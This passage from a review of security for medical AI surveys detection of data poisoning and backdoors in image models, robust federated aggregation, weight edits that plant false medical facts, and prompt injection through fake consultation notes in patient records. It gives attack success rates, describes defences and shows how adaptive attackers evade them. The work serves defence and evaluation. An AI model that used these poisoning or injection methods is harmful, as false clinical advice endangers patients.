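where ā is the average. Suppose nine genuine images lie at 0 along this direction and one poisoned image lies at 5. The average is 0.5, so the genuine images score 0.25 and the poisoned one scores 20.25. The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Activation clustering also examines images one label at a time. It condenses each image's features to about ten numbers and uses those numbers to sort the images into two groups. It flags one group as suspicious if it is much smaller than the other. The method needs a size limit because it always produces two groups, even when every image is genuine. Tamang flagged the smaller group only if it contained at most 35% of the images with that label.

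Tamang then combined the methods into a fused score for each image, equal to half its spectral rank within its label plus half its clustering flag. The flag is 1 if the image is in a suspicious group and 0 otherwise. In the table below, the target label is the one the attacker gave to the poisoned images.

| Training images | Poisoned, of all images | Poisoned, of target label | Attack success | Spectral AUC | Poison caught by clustering | Fused AUC |
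|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 89.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Everyday photographs | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Everyday photographs | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 81.1% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Everyday photographs | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 54.5% | 0% | 54.5% |

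Nearly all of fusion's apparently large improvement over the spectral method on X-rays comes from the use of ranks. Images are ranked within their own label, so the most unusual clean pneumonia X-ray ranks as high as the most suspicious poisoned image in the other label. Even a method that placed every poisoned image above every clean one with the same label would therefore have an AUC of only 98.6%, 94.1% and 90.0% at the three poisoning rates. The spectral method's measured AUCs are almost identical to these, so it was already close to perfect on these images, and fusion mainly undid a loss that the ranking had caused.

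Both methods failed when half the images with the target label were poisoned. Clustering flagged nothing, probably because the suspicious group was over the 35% limit. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but it may be because the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both get the same score. For example, if five images are at 0 and five are at 5, the average is 2.5 and all ten score 2.5², or 6.25.

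This could easily happen with a rare disease. Suppose only 250 scans in a collection of a million had a certain diagnosis. If an attacker added 250 poisoned scans under that label, half of the scans with the label would be poisoned, but the collection would grow by only 0.025%.

The other danger is deleting genuine images. When no images were poisoned, clustering flagged no X-rays in five runs. On the photographs, it flagged 1,731 clean images in one run and 1,499 in another, about 3% of the set, and none in the other three. Tamang suspects that it sometimes picks up natural subgroups within a label. In a medical collection, such a subgroup might be children, or patients too ill to leave their beds for an X-ray, and removing their images would make the model worse for them. The study measures only detection, so it does not show how accurate a model would be after retraining without the flagged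 images.

Tamang used X-rays 28 pixels wide with a plain white square as the trigger, and did not test triggers designed to evade detection. Khan and colleagues found that images with their faint, learned trigger did not form a single cluster, so methods that rely only on image features may work less well against it.

### When the data stay in different hospitals

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a central server, which averages them, updates the model and sends it back for another round. No one can search the whole training set for poisoned data, because each hospital holds only its own patients' records.

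The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a calculation that one extreme value cannot move far. The median takes the middle value for each weight. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose five hospitals each propose a change to one weight:

| Fifth hospital | Proposed changes | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
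| An attacker | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, −5.00 | −0.90 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Honest, with unusual patients | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the first row, the attacker pulls the mean far below zero but hardly affects the other two results. In the second, the fifth hospital might be a children's hospital whose patients do need a larger change. Both robust methods ignore how large a change it proposes, so the result would be the same if it had proposed 0.20 or 60.

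*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves how well these methods can work. For the trimmed mean, the error is at most of the order of

α / √n + 1 / √(nm)

where α is the share of sites that misbehave, n is the number of cases at each site and m is the number of sites. Recruiting more hospitals shrinks the second term. It does nothing for the first if the same share of them are attackers, though more cases at each hospital would help. The proof treats all the sites' data as samples from one population, an assumption that the children's hospital breaks.

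Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effects of real differences between sites, using heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. Medical collaborations are often this small, and some methods can't work with so few members. Bulyan, for example, needs at least seven hospitals to resist a single attacker. With four hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is the same as the median.

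Giving larger hospitals more weight can let one of them control the result. In the skin collection, one centre had 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median sorts the proposed values, counts each in proportion to the hospital's images and takes the middle one. Because this centre had more than half the total weight, it always supplied the middle value, and the other five had no influence. When this centre was the attacker, the attack itself reduced balanced accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points for the methods that depended on these weights.

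The robust methods that counted every centre equally lost only 2.3 to 3.8 points to the same centre's attack. They lost another 7.5 to 10.4 points because they no longer had that centre's honest images. Robust aggregation can keep out a malicious update, but it can't replace the data an honest centre would have contributed.

Malkani also found that most of the equal-weight methods gave the least influence to whichever site sent the most unusual updates. In the heart study, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss site with 30 training patients. In the other two collections, larger sites tended to lose influence. A method that protects against one bad hospital can therefore make the model less suitable for an honest hospital's patients, even when there is no attack. *FedAgain* (2026), a study of kidney stone identification, adds that using the median typically makes training slower and its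 results more variable when there are no attackers.

Malkani's reported attack losses do not include an attack that hides its changes within the normal variation between hospitals, because the comparison method would have given misleading results for it. Abtahi and colleagues consider robust aggregation inadequate against such attackers. Malkani also measured overall performance, which a backdoor is designed to leave unchanged, so the results don't show whether median aggregation would block one.

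### Repairing a model that may have a backdoor

A hospital that downloads a finished model usually cannot inspect the training data or other hospitals' updates. Khan and colleagues designed a defence called DePLe for this situation. It defends against backdoors in learned prompts, which are extra values that adapt a foundation model to a task. DePLe uses the suspect prompt and some clean, labelled images, 32 per diagnosis in the tests.

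DePLe keeps the suspect prompt, p′, as a fixed reference and trains a new one, p, to make this quantity as small as possible:

CE(p) − (1/c) × Σᵢ ‖T(p′, yᵢ) − T(p, yᵢ)‖²

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean images, c is the number of diagnoses, and T turns a prompt and the name of diagnosis yᵢ into a list of numbers. The first term rewards correct diagnoses. The second rewards lists from the new prompt that are far from those of the suspect prompt. The attacker had arranged the suspect prompt's lists so that images with the trigger would match the wrong diagnosis. All the lists have the same length as vectors, which limits how much the second term can contribute.

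Khan and colleagues tested DePLe on four models, each with three collections of images. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP read chest X-rays from the COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC collections. PLIP and QuiltNet read tissue images from Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath. Four simpler defences altered each image before the model read it: blurring, JPEG compression, feature squeezing (here a filter that smooths out fine detail) and pixel deflection (which disturbs individual pixels). Averaged over the twelve combinations, the results were:

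| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 96.4% |
| Blurring | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| JPEG compression | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| Feature squeezing | 73.7% | 81.0% |
| Pixel deflection | 47.1% | 64.1% |
| DePLe | 76.8% | 39.6% |

DePLe is clearly the best of these on average, and it is one of the few medical defences that does not seem to reduce accuracy for ordinary patients. Clean accuracy rose in nine of the twelve combinations, but it fell in all three for BioMedCLIP, by up to 5.9 points.

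But DePLe's protection was uneven. The attack success rate fell to 5.1% for MedCLIP on the COVID X-rays but only to 66.6% for QuiltNet on Kather. In four of the twelve combinations, the trigger still worked more than half the time. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, since an inaccurate model will sometimes give the attacker's label by chance. Even so, a hospital could not assume a prompt was safe just because it had been treated with DePLe.

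Instead of using DePLe, a hospital with 32 clean images per diagnosis could discard the suspect prompt and train a new one in the ordinary way. Khan and colleagues report that DePLe's gains in clean accuracy disappear without the suspect prompt as a reference, but they do not give the attack success rate for this simpler remedy. They also tested DePLe only on prompts that had a backdoor, so its effect on harmless prompts is unknown, and most prompts that a hospital downloads will probably be harmless.

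Using the suspect prompt with a different model does not reliably disable the backdoor. Backdoors made for MedCLIP remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, though those made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Khan and colleagues leave testing against attackers who know about DePLe to future work, so the 39.6% figure applies to an attacker who did not expect it.

### Checking a language model's answers against known medicine

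Finding poisoned text in billions of documents is harder than searching a set of X-rays. Alber and colleagues instead checked what the finished model wrote. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them, such as "aspirin may treat headache". GPT-4 breaks the model's answer into statements of this form, and a second program finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph. If the graph does not contain the resulting statement, the check flags the claim as potentially harmful. It handles negative statements separately because the second program tended to match "does not treat" with "treats".

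The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall, R (the share of harmful passages that the check flags), with precision, P (the share of flagged passages that are really harmful):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

The check's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, depends on how common harmful passages are in the test. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* confirms a precision of 80.3% and adds that the check classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

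A working medical model should produce far less harmful text than that. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. The check would catch nine of them but also flag about 560 of the 990 harmless answers, so only about one in 60 flagged answers would be harmful. If the software blocked every flagged answer, doctors would lose more than half of the model's useful output.

Many of these false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, because the check can't distinguish between false statements and true ones that the graph lacks. The supplement reports a test with a different graph, which contained only about 11% of the true relationships. Recall rose slightly, to 94.5%, but by the same calculation the check flagged about 92% of harmless passages.

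New findings are a particular problem for checks against a knowledge graph. When a trial shows that an old drug helps with another disease, a graph built before the trial will not contain the link, so the check will flag correct advice until someone updates the graph. The graph may also still contain a treatment that doctors have since abandoned, and the check will let that advice through. Frequent updates would help, but they would also give attackers another source to corrupt. Software could show flagged answers with a warning and a request to check a current guideline, though more than half of all answers would carry the warning.

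The check also does not change the poisoned model. Alber and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by instructing the model to follow the best evidence, giving it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. The model had 4 billion parameters and had not learned to follow instructions, so the instructions and abstracts might work better on a modern assistant.

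### Detecting changes to a finished language model

An attacker who can alter a finished model does not need to poison its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed about 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false medical facts, and tested the method with 1,025 such facts. The altered models repeated the falsehoods when the researchers reworded the question or raised the subject in another context. One described a blood pressure drug as a treatment for high blood sugar.

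Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. It averages over a lot of text, so one false fact barely changes it. A knowledge graph might catch the blood pressure example, but Han and colleagues also describe a model that gave a paracetamol dose twice the safe daily amount. None of the relationships listed in Alber and colleagues' supplement concerns doses, so their knowledge graph check would probably miss this error.

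Han and colleagues propose comparing a downloaded model's hash with the one its developer published. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight almost always changes it. If the two hashes differ, the file is not the original. This check takes little computation and doesn't affect accuracy. It can't help if the model was already poisoned when the developer published it, and legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash. Han and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a permanent record of every update and requiring each new version to pass medical tests. They have not tried this on a large scale, and their own results suggest that such tests would miss a well-chosen falsehood.

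Fine-tuning can also hide malicious changes. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several models on harmful answers to questions about 1,000 hospital patients. The poisoned version of GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine to 20.4% of test patients, compared with 99.5% for a version fine-tuned on good answers. The poisoned version recommended a dangerous drug combination to 60.2% of patients, compared with 0.5% for the other version.

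These attacks used far more poisoned data than the range given by Abtahi and colleagues. With other mixtures of good and bad answers, harm generally increased with the share of poisoned data, and for some tasks it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on medical benchmarks. Most of their comparisons support this, but the model poisoned against vaccines scored 69.9% on one benchmark where the clean version scored 73.6%, a larger gap than chance would easily explain. A hospital would struggle to detect poisoning from such a gap because it would have no clean version for comparison.

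Fine-tuning Llama-3.3 70B, an openly available model, with more poisoned answers produced larger changes to its weights. Large changes are therefore a possible sign of poisoning, but an inspector can't tell whether they are unusually large without a clean version of the model to compare. Shrinking the largest changes cut the success rate of attacks meant to make the model recommend unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72%, but it helped less on the tasks that were easiest to attack. GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling malicious answers from clean ones. Guessing would normally do much better, so this figure probably counts only the malicious answers, which would mean GPT-4 accepted nearly all of them.

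A more promising test is to reword a question and see whether the model's answer changes. Rewording lowered the average success rate of the fine-tuning attacks by 42.65% on GPT-4o and 16.87% on Llama-3.3 70B. Rewording can also cause problems for ordinary patients if it loses a clinical detail, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. When the attacker expected the defence and used reworded questions during fine-tuning, rewording lowered the success rate by only 10.46% on GPT-4o and raised it by 1.08% on Llama-3.3 70B.

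## Can clinical language models resist misleading text planted in a record?

Clinical language models do not resist planted text well on their own. In tests from 2026, one false passage typically overturned between a fifth and two thirds of the answers a model had first got right. The best defence described below cuts this to between 4% and 7% on exam questions and hardly affects accuracy when no false text is present. But it also discards some correct specialist advice and assumes that the test results in the record are true.

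### Why clinical text is hard to defend

Outside medicine, an injected passage usually contains a command, such as one to forward someone's emails. There is little reason for an ordinary web page to contain commands for an AI system, so a filter can treat them as suspicious.

A patient record is full of recommendations and instructions that the model is supposed to use. An attacker can write that the specialists recommend reassurance, and the sentence will look just like a real consultation note. It contains no command to detect. It is suspicious only because it is wrong for this patient, and recognising that requires some medical reasoning.

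### How often does planted text work?

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study led from Asan Medical Center in Seoul, Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between patients and chatbots. Half were controls, and in the other 108, software altered the patient's message on its way to the model, adding either a slanted reading of the patient's own details or invented research. The model then gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 69.4% of the altered conversations.

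The three models in that test, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and cheap. Lee and colleagues then tried three stronger models from 2025 on a single scenario, in which the attacker tried to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate for the attack as low as about 55%, and the models may behave differently in other scenarios.

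This attacker controlled the patient's own message, which most people who can write in a record could not do. *MPIB* tested 13 older models with attacks in the user's question and with attacks in a retrieved document. With no defence, 64% to 99% of answers were severely harmful when the attack was in the question, and 2% to 64% when it was in a document. Document attacks still led to at least moderate harm in 53% to 92% of cases. All these figures are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers gave an unusable verdict about 27% of the time, and *MPIB* counts those cases as unsafe.

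In a *Lancet Digital Health* study published online in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested language models on real hospital discharge notes. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each note. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai, which led the work, puts the study at nine leading models and more than a million prompts in *Can Medical AI Lie?*, but *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts.

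The models accepted false information about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). They accepted almost 47% of the false recommendations planted in discharge notes and 9% of health myths from Reddit, even though the basic prompt instructed them to identify incorrect or fabricated information. Larger models generally did better.

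The Reddit myths were different claims from those in the hospital notes and may have been easier to recognise, so the gap between 47% and 9% doesn't prove that models trust hospital notes more. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *MedMisBench* because they randomly assigned a source to each false claim. Claims with an official source, such as a guideline, overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with 65.2% for plain statements with no source and 18.5% for claims presented as the patient's own belief. An attacker therefore gains little by inventing an authority, and models seem mainly to discount what patients think.

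### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have replaced all those in the *JAMA Network Open* study. Zhou and colleagues tested several models from early 2026, though these have since been replaced too. They inserted one false sentence into each of 10,932 medical questions to support a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Among questions each model had first answered correctly, the attack succeeded on 36.1% for GPT-5.4, 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the false sentence, Gemini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 (83.5% against 81.3%), so a model's exam score is a poor guide to how well it resists misleading text.

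Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. It lowered the attack success rate by about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but raised it by 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 16.5 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One possible explanation is that exam questions normally contain only true information, so a model that reasons carefully from a made-up rule may be treating the rule as part of the question.

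Some of these failures may also be reasonable answers. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked a sample of the questions and found that the official answer was still correct in only 84.3% of them after the misleading text was added. The panel also reviewed 89 answers from three strong configurations and judged that 34 (38.2%) were wrong because of the planted text and could cause serious harm. But 75 of the 89 answers (84%) were wrong, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on only 70% of the full benchmark, so the sample probably contained unusually many failures.

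The attack was much weaker when the model also saw a true statement supporting the right answer, even if each wrong answer had a false statement supporting it. The average attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and was below 10% for the stronger commercial models. This is encouraging for patients whose records contain several accurate notes, although an attacker might choose a patient whose record has few notes.

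A clinician may not be able to tell that a planted sentence influenced an answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested three reasoning models on *MedMisBench* questions. The models mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of cases in their written reasoning, where it was available, but in only 7% to 90% of cases in their final answers. A bare assertion of the wrong answer misled the models 10 to 27 percentage points more often than made-up evidence, and they disclosed it less often. Frontier developers generally withhold the full reasoning, the only place where the study could reliably detect the influence.

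### Prompts, detectors and trained models

Developers have three main types of defence against planted text.

Developers can change the prompt to warn the model that the record may contain text meant to mislead it, to repeat the task after the record (a "sandwich"), or to put markers around the record so that the model treats it as data. These methods need few resources and leave the model unchanged.

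Detectors can check a record for injected text. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores how much a text looks like an injection. DataSentinel gives a language model a task with a known answer while it reads the record, and treats a wrong answer as a sign that something in the record interfered. PromptArmor asks a language model to find the injected text and then removes it.

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model trained this way.

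In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) compared these defences on 591 medical exam questions from MedQA. They ended each patient's case with a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of their eight attacks used commands and six used persuasion, such as a fake consultation note. The table shows results for MDAgents, a system that assigns each case to one AI "clinician" or a team of them, depending on the case's complexity. Its agents ran on either Qwen3.8-27B or Llama-3.3-70B. The last two columns give the average results for commands and for persuasion, and the bottom row is Sakib and colleagues' own defence.

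| Defence | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: clean accuracy | Llama: attack success | Llama: clean accuracy | Llama: commands | Llama: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% | 98% | 48% |
| Warning | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 98% | 49% |
| Sandwich | 25.7% | 90.5% | 55.5% | 78.2% | 96% | 42% |
| Markers | 27.8% | 90.5% | 62.0% | 80.2% | 98% | 50% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% | 0% | 48% |
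| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 89.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% | 14% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% | 2% | 31% |
| Meta-SecAlign | not tested | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% | 74% | 48% |
| Findings check | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% | 15% | 5% |

Using several agents did not reliably protect against attacks. With Qwen, attacks succeeded slightly less often against MDAgents than against a single model (26.8% compared with 28.7%), but with Llama they succeeded more often (60.9% compared with 52.2%). A team can outvote one mistaken member, but here every agent read the same planted passage. With Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of clean records and almost two thirds of attacked ones.

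Warnings helped Qwen a little but did not help Llama. Zhou and colleagues also tested a warning on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, and it lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 14 points. The warning told the models exactly what to watch for, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the remaining failures. In *MPIB*, instructing a model to prioritize its system prompt sometimes made results worse. For the smallest Llama model tested, this instruction raised the share of harmful answers to poisoned documents from 57.8% to 75.0%.

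PromptGuard 2 blocked every planted command but none of the persuasive text, so its average in the table depends on how many of the eight attacks were commands. It appears to have raised no false alarms on clean records that the system answered correctly, which is better than the image detectors described earlier. But the system gives no answer for a flagged record, so an attacker could still plant a command to stop it from answering for one patient.

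Meta-SecAlign lowered MDAgents' clean accuracy by 19.5 points and prevented few attacks. The attack success rate counts only cases that the system first got right, so it leaves out the answers that the defence itself made wrong. If every answer that was first correct stayed correct unless it moved to the attacker's choice, about 28% of all answers would be right under attack with Meta-SecAlign, compared with about 32% for the undefended system. On these figures, the defence makes the system less accurate whether or not anyone attacks it. A single model lost less clean accuracy, falling from 83.2% to 76.5%. Agents in a team have to act on what other agents write, and training a model to ignore instructions in the text it reads may interfere with that, though Sakib and colleagues did not test this explanation.

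Other kinds of training may work better. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that targeted training helped models respond accurately to illogical medical requests, but those requests came from users, not from text planted in a record.

Defences can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *MPIB*'s most elaborate defence, which filters both the question and the retrieved documents, raised wrongful refusals from 16.0% to 33.6% for Meditron-70B, a medical model, but only from 3.1% to 3.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B. Some of *MPIB*'s apparent successes are based on very few cases. For the same Qwen model, a simple hardened prompt cut severe harm caused by poisoned documents from 7.8% to 1.6%, but this was a fall from five cases to one out of 64.

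Web search can also help a model resist misleading text. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool on the benchmark's hardest questions, the attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Flash-Lite model still failed 40.7% of the time with the same tool. An attacker who could also plant false pages online might do better, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

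### Checking judgments against the patient's findings

When a system had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues showed the same model the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. It had the medical knowledge to see the problem but did not use it when the passage was part of the record. Sakib and colleagues based their defence on this result. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly found that models went along with flawed medical requests even though they had the knowledge to identify the flaw.

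Sakib and colleagues illustrate the defence's five steps with the case of a newborn exposed to HIV. MDAgents first correctly recommends zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After someone adds a note attributing a different view to an expert consensus, it recommends reassurance and follow-up instead.

1. A small language model labels each sentence as a finding or a judgment. Findings are what the patient reported and what staff observed or measured. Judgments are diagnoses, recommendations and instructions. In the sentences shown from the newborn's record, there is one finding and two judgments: the planted note, and a true statement that a detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk.
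2. A larger model screens the judgments to see whether any of them supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands. Here, the planted note supports reassurance, so the process continues.
3. The same larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer. It has instructions to ignore who is supposed to have made the claim, so "expert consensus" counts for nothing. The statement about high risk passes and the planted note fails.
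4. The software removes the judgments that failed and leaves the rest of the record as it was.
5. The original system answers again from the shortened record. It now recommends zidovudine.

Separating findings from judgments prevents planted text from being used as evidence for itself. When Sakib and colleagues omitted this step, the fake consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. They also tried using a single call to have the model list every sentence that the patient's findings did not support. This flagged parts of the genuine case description and made the system answer again for 88% of records, compared with 40% for the full method.

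The defence cut attack success against MDAgents from 26.8% to 3.7% with Qwen and from 60.9% to 7.4% with Llama. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 and 0.2 points, or one or two questions out of 591, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Results were similar on 100 questions with MedGemma, a medical model. On three sets of *MedMisBench* questions, the defence cut attack success against MDAgents with Qwen from 25–36% to about 5%.

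The check gives less complete protection on *MPIB*, where the system writes its own recommendation instead of choosing an option. The share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. Severe harm fell more sharply for MDAgents with Llama, from 10.0% to 2.1%. *MPIB* counts any harmful answer, including one the system might have given without an attack, so planted text may not have caused all of the remaining harm.

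Most of the misses come from the third step. Among records where the system had followed the planted text, the first step labelled that text as a judgment 97% of the time, the second sent the record on 96% of the time, and the third rejected the text 87% of the time. Multiplying these rates shows that the three steps together catch about 81% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The findings check and PromptGuard 2 have different weaknesses. With Llama, the check still let through about 15% of commands, all of which PromptGuard 2 caught. Sakib and colleagues did not test the two together, but if neither interfered with the other, average attack success would fall from 7.4% to about 3.7%, though a record with a planted command would get no answer.

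### What happens to correct advice?

The check only slightly reduced accuracy on exam questions without planted text, but it could reduce accuracy more on hospital records. Exam questions mostly describe symptoms and test results and leave the conclusion to the candidate, so the check intervened in only about 1% of those without planted text. Hospital records contain many real judgments that the check could remove by mistake.

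To measure this, Sakib and colleagues added a true note, written in the same style as the fake consensus note but supporting the correct answer. With Qwen, the true note raised MDAgents' accuracy on MedQA from 89.3% to 98.1%, but only to 92.6% with the check switched on, so the check removed more than half of the benefit. On the hardest questions, the note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the check and to 52% with it.

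The model can confirm a judgment only if it has enough medical knowledge. Of the true notes whose removal led to a wrong answer, 92% were for questions that the system also got wrong without a note. The check therefore tends to discard a specialist's advice on the cases where it would be most useful. A specialist may also have examined the patient and noticed something that nobody recorded. The model can't distinguish sound advice based on that observation from a forgery if it has only the recorded findings.

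The break-even formula used earlier for images estimates how common attacks must be before the check improves accuracy overall. With Qwen, the check keeps about 20 more answers in every 100 right under attack. If ordinary records contain nothing that it might wrongly remove, the check lowers accuracy on them by 0.3 points and breaks even when about 1.5% of records contain an attack. If every ordinary record contained a true note like the one in the test, the drop would be 5.5 points and the break-even share about 21%. Real hospitals should fall somewhere in between, because few notes state the answer to the clinician's question so directly.

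Sakib and colleagues also tried deleting every judgment that the second step had flagged in a record, without checking it. In a smaller test with Qwen, this lowered the attack success rate from 10–12% to 5–7%. But on the hardest questions with a true note, accuracy fell from 52% to 40%.

A hospital could reduce the trade-off by showing the clinician what the check removed and letting them restore it. Sakib and colleagues suggest that giving the checker access to trusted medical references might also help.

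### Does the check hold when the attacker knows about it?

Sakib and colleagues tested two stronger attackers on 100 questions with Qwen. The first knew how the defence worked and wrote one attack against each of its three checking stages:

| Aim of the attack on MDAgents | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass off a recommendation as a finding | 19% | 3% |
| Argue against the other options without naming the target | 52% | 13% |
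| State that someone has already verified the recommendation | 38% | 7% |

These are good results for a defence when the attacker knows how it works. The attack that named no target succeeded most often, probably because each of its statements looks more reasonable than an outright recommendation of the wrong treatment.

The second attacker was a language model that saw the system's answer after each attempt and could rewrite its text up to five times. With the check in place, it succeeded against MDAgents in 27% to 31% of cases, compared with 64% to 77% without it. The attacker was not told about the defence, so the attack is not adaptive in the sense used for the image defences above, although Sakib and colleagues call it adaptive.

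Much of this attacker's success may have come from having several tries. One of its two starting texts succeeded 4.4% of the time in the main test against the defended system. Six independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in about 24% of cases, close to the measured 27%. Someone who can keep editing the text and querying the model again is therefore a greater concern for a hospital than someone who writes in a record once and never sees the result. Limiting repeated queries would help against the first kind of attacker.

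Neither test gave attackers both knowledge of the defence and repeated attempts. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may succeed more often if they use the defence's own models to refine the text. As with the image defences, a test by an outside team would be more useful than another round of attacks by the original team.

### What if the findings are false?

The method depends on the recorded findings being true. If someone changed the viral load in the newborn's case from detectable to undetectable, the first step would label the false result as a finding because it looks like a measurement. The checker might then remove the true statement that the baby is at high risk, because the record would no longer support it.

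The instructions for the first step class past diagnoses, current medicines and imaging results as findings, along with laboratory values. That is sensible for a real record, since the model can't re-examine an old scan, but it means the check would also accept a made-up history of diabetes or a false imaging report as fact. Sakib and colleagues put altered findings outside the scope of their defence and say that someone has to check them at the source of the data.

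Some evidence suggests that models are bad at questioning findings. Medical Economics (2025) describes a Mount Sinai study in which six older models repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, laboratory values and clinical signs in up to 83% of simulated cases. A cautionary prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A model could in principle recognise that a disease doesn't exist, but a false potassium result within the normal range looks the same as a real one.

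Comparing a patient's results with one another might catch careless forgeries. For example, a kidney test that returns to normal overnight after months of decline is suspicious. But real results sometimes change suddenly too, often when the patient most needs attention, so a system that discarded surprising values would be dangerous. It would be safer to flag the value and have staff compare it with the laboratory's own copy.

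### From exam questions to hospital records

The records in these tests are much simpler than real ones. An exam question is a short, consistent description of one patient with one best answer. A hospital record may span years and contain contradictions, abandoned diagnoses and paragraphs copied from older notes. "Likely pneumonia" may have been reasonable on Monday but wrong by Wednesday. The checker would have to decide which findings each judgment was based on at the time, which the MedQA tests did not require.

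The second step would also save less work on real records. It skips the check when no judgment supports the system's answer, but in a real record a doctor has usually reached the same answer and written it down. Most records would therefore go to the checker, which would have more true judgments to assess and more chances to remove one by mistake.

Cost should not be an obstacle. The check uses about 8,000 tokens per MedQA record, or about $2 per 1,000 records at public prices. Most of those tokens go to labelling sentences one at a time, so a record with a hundred times as many sentences might cost about 20 cents. Sakib and colleagues do not report how long the check takes, which could matter more than cost in an emergency department.

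The discharge notes from Omar and colleagues' study would make a good next test. They are real documents with known false recommendations, and the researchers offer the dataset to hospitals and developers as a stress test. They would also be harder for the findings check than a fake note naming the wrong treatment, because nothing in a patient's blood pressure or blood count contradicts the advice to drink cold milk. The checker would have to know that the advice is wrong, and the models in that study missed almost half of such errors.

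## Can hospitals rely on secure systems, signed data and clinicians instead?

Hospitals can rely on these measures only partly. Digital signatures could expose most tampering between the scanner and the model without reducing the model's accuracy on unaltered scans, but few scanners seem to create them. Secure networks make attacks harder, though AI models have now broken into a well-defended network in a simulation. Clinicians are a useful check if they read the scan themselves, but not if they reach their decision in conversation with a manipulated model.

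### Has anyone manipulated a clinical model?

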